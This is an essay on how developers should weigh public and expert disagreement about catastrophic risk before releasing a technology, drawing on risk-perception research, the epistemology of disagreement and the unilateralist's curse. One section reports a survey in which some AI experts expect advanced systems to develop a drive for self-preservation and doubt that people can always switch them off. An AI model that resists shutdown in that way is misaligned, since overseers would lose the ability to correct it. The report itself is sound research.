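Judgements about catastrophic potential involve both facts and values. Someone who is right about all the numbers can still think that one accident with 10,000 victims is worse than 10,000 separate deaths, perhaps because it would destroy a whole town. But other people may be wrong about how large an accident could be. When the researchers combined people's answers about nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300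 prompt deaths, and that the odds against one in a given year were about 2,000,000 to 1. These figures are not quite comparable, because prompt deaths exclude later cancers. Still, whether an accident could kill 3,300 people or 100,000 is a question of fact, however much people care about catastrophes.

Unfamiliarity is mostly a reason to doubt the risk estimate, since a new technology has a short record and anyone's figure for it is less certain. If that is all that worries people, their worry should fade as the record gets longer.

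Dread is the hardest to classify, because it might reflect either a reasonable view that some ways of dying are worse than others or simple confusion. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, noted that people dread nuclear power but not diagnostic X-rays, though both involve radiation, and suggested that nuclear power's link to nuclear weapons may explain the difference. If people dread reactors because they picture bombs, correcting that picture ought to remove the dread. But a patient also chooses her X-ray and benefits from it herself, and it cannot expose a whole county to radiation. Someone could dread reactors but not X-rays for those reasons without being confused.

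### Evidence that the public makes mistakes

Slovic and colleagues thought lay people were wrong about some things. In one of the studies they described, students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. The participants overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. They thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, which actually killed 11 times as many, and that accidents killed as many as diseases, which killed about 15 times as many.

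These errors resembled the biases in newspaper coverage. Two newspapers on opposite coasts carried about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Even after controlling for the true frequencies, people's estimates correlated strongly with the number of deaths each paper reported from each cause (0.85 and 0.89). Slovic and colleagues attributed this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They acknowledged that people's existing concerns might also influence what newspapers print.

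Small probabilities are especially hard to judge. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) wrote in *Risk Within Reason* that people have great difficulty telling a risk of one in ten million from one in 100,000, which is a hundred times larger. This difficulty matters for the limits in the invented case as well as for the estimates. A respondent who would accept 0.01% but not 0.1% may have a firm standard or may just have ticked the smallest number on the page.

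Experts make similar errors when they have to go beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues described seven internationally known engineers who predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, but couldn't tell by how much. So the public's tendency to err doesn't by itself show that the developer's figure should be used instead.

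### Sunstein and the cultural evaluators

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew strong conclusions from research of this kind in *Laws of Fear* (2005). According to *Fear of Democracy*, a critical review by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), he catalogued the mental and social mechanisms that inflate public fears, and proposed giving authority to experts who would be largely insulated from politics and rely on cost-benefit analysis. In *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein uses the title term for both fear without significant danger and neglect of serious danger. He attributes both to bounded rationality, the limits on attention and reasoning that lead people to rely on shortcuts.

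Sunstein's position is most persuasive when the facts are clear. Suppose a laboratory mixes up its samples, and a town demands an expensive filter for a chemical that is not in its water. Officials who refuse to build the filter don't override the residents' values, because the residents want clean water and already have it. They would presumably rather spend the money on something that protects them. In a passage that the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) quotes, he grants that it is undemocratic for officials to neglect people's values, but maintains that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact".

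Dan Kahan of Yale Law School, Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil replied that real disputes about risk are seldom like this. They appealed to cultural cognition, which Kahan and Slovic (2006) define in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* as a disposition to adopt factual beliefs about risk that express one's cultural evaluation of the activity. For example, someone who resents corporate power may readily believe that reactors are dangerous, and someone who admires industry may readily believe that they are safe. In a response to a later article by Kahan, Huang sets out the three models of the public that this debate produced: people weigh risks rationally, they weigh them irrationally (Sunstein's model), or they are cultural evaluators (Kahan's).

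The best argument for Kahan's side is that officials who discard a false belief can also discard the objection behind it. If an objection to corporate power reaches them only as an inflated estimate of radiation deaths, they reject the objection when they reject the estimate. They may never notice, because it looked like a mistake about radiation. *Fear of Democracy* also charges that expert cost-benefit analysis "systematically detaches law from popular understandings of the ideal society".

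Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, not an alternative to it. One mechanism he cited is social influence. People pick up beliefs about danger from like-minded people around them, which does not make those beliefs more accurate.

He is right that a belief can be false whatever its origin. If an accident could not kill 100,000 people, a person's resentment of corporations doesn't change that, and a law based on the figure will serve her badly. But his argument applies to anyone with colleagues, including the developer's engineers, who work among people who share their outlook and have reasons to hope the product is safe. Social influence is therefore as good a reason to check the developer's 0.1% as to doubt the public's 5%.

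Sunstein's argument also leaves the underlying evaluation unchanged. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic claimed that a commitment to democracy forbids "simply dismissing" popular perceptions as products of bounded rationality. That is compatible with correcting those perceptions. Someone whose fear of reactors expresses a dislike of corporate power will still dislike it once she knows the correct number of deaths, and Sunstein himself holds that officials may not neglect her values. To avoid neglecting them, officials must find out what those values are, and they can't learn that from a list of the public's factual errors.

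The psychological dispute therefore matters less than the length of the exchange might suggest. Even if every culturally motivated belief is a kind of error, it may still be a clue to a difference in values, which is not an error. In 2016, looking back on the exchange, the Cultural Cognition Project still hoped for democratic procedures that would help people with different worldviews agree on what the best available evidence shows. Sunstein would have little reason to object to that goal, though he might doubt that officials should wait for it to be met.

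Slovic and colleagues reported that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, some people concluded that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others took the accident as confirmation that the safety systems worked. Kahan might attribute this split to a difference in culture, while Sunstein, on the other side of the legal debate, might attribute it to a common tendency to fit new evidence to old beliefs. On either explanation, publishing more facts may not bring opponents together.

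Kahan also offered a defence of Sunstein's programme that Sunstein had not made. In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), he suggested that reasoning about consequences helps a divided society avoid fighting over whose way of life the law endorses. People who detest each other's values may still agree on a limit for a pollutant if they argue only about illness. This is a real advantage, and the review in the *Harvard Law Review* called it perhaps the best defence available. However, it depends on a body that all sides can regard as neutral. A developer that presents its choice of a 0.5% limit as a technical matter also avoids a fight over values, but does so by imposing its own values.

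### Correcting the facts and keeping the values

One compromise between the two sides is to correct people's estimates, leave their limits alone, and see who still objects. In the invented case, the developer replaces each person's estimate with its own 0.1% and compares that figure with the person's limit. The median limit is 0.01%, so at least half the public has a limit that low or lower and still objects. If the median limit had been 1%, at least half the public would accept the release given the corrected figure. The median limit is enough to draw these conclusions because everyone now uses the same estimate.

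Correction can also create objectors. Take the three people from the earlier discussion of polls:

| Person | Own estimate | Limit | Verdict on own estimate | Verdict at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001% | 0.01% | accepts | objects |
| B | 5% | 10% | accepts | accepts |
| C | 6% | 0.001% | objects | objects |

After the correction, A also objects, because she had thought the release was a hundred times safer than the developer believes it is. A developer that corrects only people who overestimate the risk will miss her and count her as a supporter, even though her support depends on a mistake.

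The method assumes that a person's limit stays the same when their estimate of the risk changes, but it may not. Some people set a strict limit to allow for error. They may demand 0.01% because they assume that companies understate risks tenfold, but would tolerate 0.1% if they were sure the figure was accurate. A limit also depends on beliefs about benefits. Opponents of nuclear power in the studies that Slovic and colleagues reviewed judged its benefits to be quite low, often because they thought that other sources of energy were adequate or that conservation could make them so. If they were wrong, correcting the error might have relaxed their limits. A developer that corrects only beliefs about harm leaves mistakes about benefits in place. Correcting those mistakes will not necessarily favour release, because some people may wrongly believe the developer's promises about benefits.

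A more basic difficulty is that people can respond differently to two accurate descriptions of the same risk. Slovic and colleagues gave seat belts as an example. A fatal accident occurs about once in 3.5 million car trips, which makes a belt seem hardly worth fastening. Over 50 years of driving, or some 40,000 trips, the chance of being killed is about 1%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figure were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered single trips, though both groups had accurate information.

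The same choice arises in the invented case. The developer's 0.1% estimate is for one release. If it makes fifty such releases and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or about 4.9%. A respondent who says 5% because she is thinking of everything the developer will release over the next decade may not disagree with its estimate. If so, changing her answer to 0.1% would not correct an error, because that figure covers only one release.

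The correct figure may also be unclear. Slovic and colleagues wrote that there were few settled facts to teach about reactor accidents, because analysts had to derive the probabilities from models and judgement. They quoted the physicist John Holdren, who thought the systems were so complicated that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis was far greater than the tiny accident probability the analysis produced. Suppose the developer's analysis has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, in which case the chance of catastrophe would be 10%. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. That exceeds the developer's own limit of 0.5%, even though nobody has questioned any step in the analysis. If the 0.1% does not already allow for such errors, people who refuse to adopt it are not resisting the facts.

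Despite these difficulties, separating the two is worth attempting. It at least prevents the developer from dismissing all objections because some rest on errors, and prevents critics from counting every alarmed answer as a considered rejection of the risk. It works best for people whose limit on acceptable risk is far from any plausible estimate of the actual risk. If someone would accept a chance of one in ten, or at most one in a million, her verdict is clear without a precise estimate.

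### When the developer does the correcting

Sunstein wanted experts who were insulated from politics. A developer's experts may meet that condition, but the developer can still influence them. The developer gains if the public's objections turn out to rest on errors, and in practice it may also decide what counts as an error, write the explanation and report how many people changed their minds.

A developer that informs the public about a risk can get the result it wants without lying. Slovic and colleagues concluded that whoever runs an information programme has "considerable ability to manipulate perceptions", because slight changes in presentation have large effects. When they asked people directly for the death rate from influenza, the average answer was 393 per 100,000 cases. When they told other people that 80 million catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many die, the answers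 implied a rate of 6 per 100,000.

Fischhoff found a comparable effect with two leaflets that one manufacturer issued for the same oral contraceptive. Readers of the patients' leaflet thought the drug made death from blood clots 5.1 times as likely, while readers of the doctors' leaflet thought 2.5 times. But readers of the patients' leaflet also gave a much lower estimate of the overall death rate, 1 in 40,000 against 1 in 2,000. A company that wanted to report reassuring results could choose which leaflet to test and which question to ask.

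Another popular way to correct people's view of a risk is to compare it with everyday risks. A table by the physicist Richard Wilson, which Slovic and colleagues reproduced, listed activities that each raise a person's chance of death by one in a million. They included eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter, because of a natural toxin, and living within five miles of a reactor for 50 years, because of a possible accident. A person can consistently eat the peanut butter and object to the reactor, because she chose to eat the peanut butter and it cannot kill her neighbours. A developer that uses such a table to show that her objection is irrational ignores her values while claiming to correct her facts.

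A completely honest developer faces a different problem, because full disclosure may raise people's estimates of the risk. Slovic and colleagues imagined an engineer who defends a nuclear waste site by listing every way radioactivity might escape and explaining why each is improbable. Some listeners might think they had not realised so much could go wrong. The developer then has an incentive to shorten the list, but if it does, people who later learn of the omissions will have good reason to distrust the rest.

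The choice of figure matters most for people whose limits lie between the competing estimates. In the invented case, a person with a limit of 0.3% accepts the release at the developer's estimate of 0.1% but objects at the outside experts' 1%. The developer can turn everyone in that range into a supporter by supplying its own figure. The choice does not affect a person with a limit of 0.01%, who objects at either figure, or one with a limit of 2%, who accepts at either.

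A developer that wants others to believe its results should therefore let somebody else run the exercise and publish the number of objectors at each serious estimate, including its critics' estimates. It should also correct errors that favour the release. The count at its own estimate of 0.1% is the most useful to it in one respect, because objections that remain at that figure cannot be blamed on an exaggerated estimate of the danger. The count at 1% shows how much of its support depends on its own estimate being right.

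## Using the disagreement as evidence about the risk

So far the developer has used its own estimate of the risk to correct the public's. It may also have to revise its own estimate, because people who reject it may have noticed something the developer missed. How much the developer should revise depends on how reliable it and its critics are.

### When equally placed people disagree

Philosophers usually begin with epistemic peers, two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who often split restaurant bills in their heads. They usually agree, and when they don't, each is right as often as the other. One evening, one gets $43 a head and the other $45. Neither is tired or drunk, and neither feels unusually sure. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally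 likely.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends this "equal weight view" with an example. Two friends who think themselves equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose the view were false, and one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that he was right whenever they disagreed about the winner. After enough disagreements, he could conclude that his friend had made most of the mistakes and that he was the better judge, based only on his own verdicts. Elga finds that absurd. A developer makes the same mistake if it concludes that its critics are unreliable just because they keep disagreeing with it.

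Elga's exact principle also covers unequal judges. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been, before thinking the question through, that you would be right in such a disagreement. If your friend calculates each person's share of a modest bill as $280 and you calculate it as $28, you may stay confident, because you would have predicted that an answer so wild would be wrong. But if your friend finds your answer equally wild, and each of you has been right in half of such disputes before, you have no more reason to be confident than your friend does.

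In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Kelly rejects the equal weight view and argues that someone who has thoroughly examined the evidence may keep her belief even though a peer strongly disagrees. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people cannot continue to disagree if they update their beliefs by the rules of probability, start from the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's opinions. Kelly replies that people who share prior probabilities already agree on what any piece of evidence would show. A developer and its critics may well disagree about how much a clean test result shows, so Aumann's theorem does not apply to them.

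In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) proposes the total evidence view as an alternative to the equal weight view. The total evidence view counts both other people's opinions and the evidence those opinions are based on. Kelly objects that, on the equal weight view, two people who have both misread the evidence could make their beliefs reasonable merely by splitting the difference.

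Kelly is right that the original evidence still matters after people have announced their opinions. But his view is hard for a developer to apply, since one that has misread its tests may feel just as sure as one that has read them correctly. It is also harder to accept when a mistake would harm somebody else. Christensen describes two doctors who have studied the same patient and favour different diagnoses, each with 65% confidence in their own. One diagnosis calls for an excruciatingly painful treatment. He thinks it would be wrong for a doctor to prescribe that treatment while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's view equally well.

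Philosophers have not settled the matter. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes the equal weight view, so anyone who does seems obliged to become less confident in it.

### Private knowledge and a stake in the answer

A developer and its critics are rarely peers. Kelly defines peers as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. The developer usually has more evidence but is more biased.

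The developer knows the results of tests it hasn't published, which safeguards it tried and abandoned, what went wrong when its own staff used the system, and what it could change after release. An outside expert who puts the risk at 1% may be allowing for failures that the developer has already ruled out. Elga gives an example of how to treat an adviser who lacks information you have. A weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. If you trust her judgement, you should adopt the figure she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than her 5% or your own guess.

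The developer can find out that figure by showing the experts its results, in confidence if necessary. If they lower their estimate from 1% to 0.2%, most of the disagreement was due to missing information. If they stay at 1%, the developer can no longer attribute their view to missing information.

But more evidence doesn't remove a bias. Christensen mentions a parent who cannot understand why her son isn't the school's first violinist. She has ample evidence of how he plays, but she misjudges it. Kelly says that someone who has trouble being objective about his own work has reason to defer to a person who can judge it objectively. A developer that will make money by releasing a system it judges safe is in a comparable position. It may read ambiguous results generously, or stop testing once the results look good.

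Non-financial interests can also have this effect. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, discusses gain-of-function research on influenza, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous. When critics challenged this work, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with closely aligned priorities, and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. Armstrong thinks it is natural for scientists to defend their field, but he sees no reason to think that these procedures for ordinary research can deal with a small chance of disaster.

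A developer's stake in the verdict can outweigh its better information, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a developer calls a safe system safe 95% of the time, but also calls a dangerous one safe 60% of the time. Its verdict of "safe" is then only about 1.6 times as likely for a safe system as for a dangerous one (95 ÷ 60). An outside panel has less information but no stake, and it judges both kinds of system correctly 80% of the time. Its verdict of "dangerous" is four times as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one (80 ÷ 20). Suppose also that danger and safety seemed equally likely beforehand, and that the panel's errors are independent of the developer's. If the developer says "safe" and the panel says "dangerous", the odds of danger are then about 2.5 to 1 (4 ÷ 1.6), a probability of about 72%.

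With the same figures, a developer's warning about its own product would be strong evidence of danger. The developer calls a dangerous system dangerous 40% of the time and a safe one dangerous only 5% of the time, so its warning would multiply the odds of danger by eight.

The panel's opinion counts because it is right 80% of the time. Being disinterested is not enough, since someone with no stake and no knowledge provides no evidence. The people exposed to a risk are not always disinterested either. Those who expect no benefit from the release lose nothing from a false alarm, and a competitor may gain from one.

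The developer must not base its choice of weights on the disagreement itself. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, argues that one has to assess an opponent's credentials independently of one's own reasoning about the disputed matter. The developer may give the public less weight because few people have studied such systems, but not because their estimate of 5% is so far from its own 0.1%.

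### Pooling the three estimates

Suppose the developer in the invented case gives its own estimate a weight of 60%, the experts' estimate 30% and the public's 10%. The simplest way to combine them is to average the probabilities. It multiplies each estimate by its weight and adds the results:

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.06% + 0.30% + 0.50% = 0.86%

Alternatively, it can average the log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p ÷ (1 − p).

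| Group | Weight | Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Weight × log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.001001 | −6.907 | −4.144 |
| Experts | 0.3 | 1% | 0.010101 | −4.595 | −1.379 |
| Public | 0.1 | 5% | 0.052632 | −2.944 | −0.294 |

The last column adds up to −5.817. To turn this back into odds, the developer raises e to the power of −5.817, which gives 0.00298. The probability is 0.00298 ÷ 1.00298, or about 0.30%.

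The same opinions with the same weights give 0.86% by one method and 0.30% by the other, and the developer's limit of 0.5% lies between them. The methods differ much less when the probabilities are not so small. In one of Kelly's examples, an agnostic gives the existence of God a probability of 0.5 and an atheist gives it 0.1. Splitting the difference puts both at 0.3, and averaging their log-odds would put them at 0.25.

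Averaging probabilities gives high estimates a lot of influence. The public's estimate has a tenth of the weight but contributes 0.50 of the average's 0.86 percentage points. If that estimate rose from 5% to 10%, perhaps because a pollster changed the wording of the question, the average would rise from 0.86% to 1.36%, but the log-odds result would rise only from 0.30% to 0.32%.

Averaging log-odds, by contrast, is vulnerable to very low estimates. If the developer lowered its estimate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the average probability would fall only from 0.86% to 0.81%, but the log-odds result would fall from 0.30% to 0.07%. Nobody can tell from experience whether the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe is 0.1% or 0.01%, so a developer with money at stake could easily persuade itself of the lower figure.

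The right method depends on what the weights mean. If each weight is the chance that a group has analysed the danger correctly, the probabilities should be averaged, because a 10% chance that the true figure is 5% adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk whatever the other groups think. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if all three groups are making noisy estimates of the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. When the main worry is that the developer's safety analysis contains a serious mistake, the first interpretation fits better, so 0.86% is the better figure. A developer that prefers 0.30% should at least publish both figures and explain its choice.

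The result depends on the weights as much as on the averaging method. With equal weights, averaging probabilities gives 2.03% and averaging log-odds gives 0.80%, both above the developer's limit. The release passes only if the developer gives its own estimate more weight than the others and also averages log-odds.

Neither average accounts for the extra evidence that independent agreement provides. Elga thinks that if 99 people you consider your equals at arithmetic independently get the same answer, and you get a different one, you should become extremely confident that they are right.

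### How much a majority adds

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result about majorities in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a vote on a question with one right answer and one wrong one. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters' errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. For 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the chance that at least 51 of them are right is

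Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.55<sup>k</sup> × 0.45<sup>101−k</sup> ≈ 84%,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101.

If each voter is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and a larger group would do worse. The theorem therefore supports the public's case only if each person is right more than half the time. The developer may not know whether this is true, since people tend to overestimate rare and vivid causes of death. If the developer thinks 55% and 45% accuracy are equally likely, the majority's verdict is no evidence either way, because the majority would be right about 84% of the time in the first case and 16% in the second, which averages to 50%.

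The theorem also requires the vote to be about a fact, such as whether the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5%. The developer therefore cannot apply it to the majority that wants delay, because whether the release should wait also depends on how much risk people will accept.

Independence is the least realistic condition. If all 101 voters believe whatever the same newspaper reports, and the newspaper is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right 55% of the time. If they divide about evenly among three newspapers, each independently right 55% of the time, the majority is still right only 57% of the time, and adding a million readers would not change that.

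People who think for themselves may still depend on the same evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List say this is arguably true of all courtroom cases and many expert panels. If the evidence is misleading one time in five, even a huge group that interprets it well will be wrong about one time in five. A developer that publishes only its reassuring tests could create this situation, and the public's agreement would then add little evidence beyond the tests.

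Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. People become better informed largely by reading the same good sources, which also makes them more likely to share mistakes. A developer that wants evidence from a large poll should therefore ask people for their reasons, since 50 people who independently noticed different faults give it better evidence than 50,000 who saw the same film.

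### Why AI experts disagree

Experts can lack independence too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their views on catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

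Their answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Halfway through the survey, respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, but it had no clear effect on their opinions.

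Many respondents didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the theory that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had only heard of it or didn't know it at all. Respondents who knew such ideas were generally more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

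If experts think the risks are overstated because they don't know the safety literature, a developer should give more weight to experts who know it. But the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey, and they were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning than other respondents were. The association is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. A developer should give familiarity extra weight only if it makes people more accurate, which the survey could not test.

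Although the experts were split, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so a developer cannot use the split to show that the sceptical half sees nothing to worry about.

The clusters make the equal weight view harder to use. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions concerning souls, rights and the treatment of the terminally ill. Because Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to compromise. Similarly, AI experts in opposite clusters can dismiss each other's estimates of the risk of catastrophe because each thinks the other is wrong about whether AI systems will have goals.

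A developer should therefore ask what evidence would change each cluster's mind, and test for it. It should also avoid treating experts who share one picture of AI as independent sources of evidence. Summarizing expert estimates in a single figure may also be misleading. If half the experts said 0.1% and half said 10%, averaging their log-odds would give about 1%, a figure none of them believes, while averaging their probabilities would give about 5%.

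### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers may be able to release similar systems, and the most optimistic of them will do so first. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. If five developers are considering a release that would be harmful, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%.

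*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) derives the general formula. If each of N agents has a probability p of mistaking a harmful act for a beneficial one, the probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the highest of several honest estimates tends to be too high. The winner of an auction often overpays for the same reason.

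Developers' errors are probably not independent, since they may read the same research and run similar tests. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would be 10% rather than 41%, though all five would then judge the harmful release safe. Commercial pressure increases the chance of a harmful release. If it raised each developer's chance of error to 20%, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 67%.

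The curse means that a developer's position relative to its rivals is also evidence about the risk. Suppose a release is as likely to be harmful as safe, and each developer independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it, whether it is harmful or safe. A developer that judges it safe, and doesn't know what the others think, should be 90% confident. If one rival has judged it harmful, that confidence should fall to 50%, as the equal weight view would suggest. If two rivals have judged it harmful, it should fall to 10%.

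Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity: someone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways to follow it:

- The agents can share their information and reasoning, though this may not produce agreement and may be dangerous if the information would help someone cause harm.
- Each agent can demand a higher estimated benefit before acting, to allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the typical error when there are two agents, and one full standard deviation when there are four.
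- The agents can keep their own beliefs but let a law, custom or majority vote decide what they do. The slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought".

In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists set a precedent for collective restraint. They agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

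The proposed vote includes only those able to act, which would exclude the public. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that this could skew the result, because an organisation that thought the project a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out. They also consider including everyone affected, on moral grounds, but do not settle whether to do so. They note that the curse is reversed when any one party can block an action. If every member of the public had a veto, the most pessimistic person would decide, and many good releases would never happen.

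### Objections to conformity

Bostrom and colleagues consider the obvious objection that if people had always followed the principle, much of what we now regard as progress might not have happened, because mavericks often achieved it against the wishes of their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. They reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than unsuccessful ones. It is also possible that other pressures already made people too timid, in which case the curse did some good by making them bolder.

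*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, takes the objection further. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of having new ideas already discourage people from acting alone, so a general principle of conformity would hold back progress even more. The post recommends arguing about specific harms instead. This is good advice when people can identify the harm in advance, but it is less helpful when they disagree about whether an unfamiliar system could cause a catastrophe. The post also counts Stanislav Petrov among its heroes, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. He fits the developer's case badly because people remember him for holding back rather than for going ahead with something dangerous.

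A commenter on the post pointed out that the curse assumes everyone is pursuing the same common good. A developer that releases a system because it accepts more risk than its rivals has not necessarily made a factual error, and the calculation above no longer shows that anything has gone wrong. The principle of conformity therefore cannot settle disagreements about limits on acceptable risk.

Armstrong accepts the theory but doubts that it matters everywhere. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even though rivals might not, because later trials are designed to detect the dangers. Entrepreneurs who are probably wrong can still benefit a society that lets most of them fail. He thinks the curse matters most for small risks of disaster, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, and in 2016 he wrote that future AI would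 combine all three. His objection would therefore exempt a developer only if someone else could catch its mistake before the harm became irreversible.

### After the developer has revised its estimate

Suppose the developer honestly shows the experts its tests, allows for its own stake, and settles on an estimate of 0.30%. The disagreement then gives it no further reason to think the release is dangerous. A forecaster who has already raised her estimate of the chance of rain because of a falling barometer should not raise it again because of the same reading. Only new evidence would justify another revision, for example if the experts found a fault when they saw the test results.

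Outsiders may reasonably doubt that a developer has fully weighed their opinions, but that doubt is about the developer's honesty or competence. It doesn't make the outsiders' opinions stronger evidence than a full weighing would show.

In the isolated version of the invented case, everyone knows that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and most of the people exposed to it still want the release delayed. Their objection cannot improve anybody's estimate. Elga, Christensen and Kelly asked what people should believe, so their arguments do not settle whether the developer still has a reason to wait. If the developer does have a reason, and the objection will have no effects, the reason must be the objection itself.

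## Counting the effects of overriding the public

When a developer releases a system that most people want delayed, those people usually find out, and some of them respond. On an instrumental view, their disagreement matters only because of consequences like these.

The most common loss is trust, and with it cooperation. A developer relies on outsiders to report faults, follow safety instructions and believe its warnings, and people who think it ignored them are less likely to do so. If it later tells users to stop using a feature immediately, many may not listen, so lost trust can make the system more dangerous as well as less profitable.

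Objectors can also act through markets and legislatures. A boycott reduces revenue quickly and needs only enough customers who can buy elsewhere, not a majority. A restrictive law takes longer to pass but is harder to undo, and it binds careful competitors as well as the developer that provoked it.

When a company goes ahead against strong opposition, its staff may conceal problems because opponents can use every fault that becomes public. Engineers may put less in writing or describe a near miss as routine, and managers who rely on their reports will then underestimate the risk. It is hard to know how often this happens, because successful concealment leaves no record.

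Finally, fear is itself a harm. Someone who lies awake worrying about a catastrophe is worse off even if it never happens, and even if she has greatly overestimated its probability.

An instrumentalist can count everyone's losses equally, the public's worry as well as the developer's lost sales. This version of the view deserves a more serious test than a selfish one that counts only the developer's losses.

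### Brent Spar

The Brent Spar was a floating oil storage buoy in the North Sea that Shell no longer needed. According to Times Higher Education, a three-year, £1 million scientific study recommended sinking it in the deep Atlantic, and Shell then applied to do so. The British government accepted the plan. The historian Claudia Hacke (2023) writes that Britain notified other European governments in advance and that none reportedly objected.

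At the end of April 1995, Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy. Hacke explains that Greenpeace feared a precedent for sinking many other oil structures. It also argued on moral grounds that the sea is not a dustbin, and that if consumers had to sort their rubbish, so should Shell. Drivers in several countries boycotted Shell's petrol stations. *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On* (Mösch, 2005) reports that calls for a boycott crossed party lines in Germany. Shell's sales there fell by more than 15% according to EBSCO's *Brent Spar occupation* and by 20% according to Reuters Events. People also damaged fifty German service stations, two of them with fire-bombs and one with bullets, and Greenpeace had to remind its supporters that it did not condone violence.

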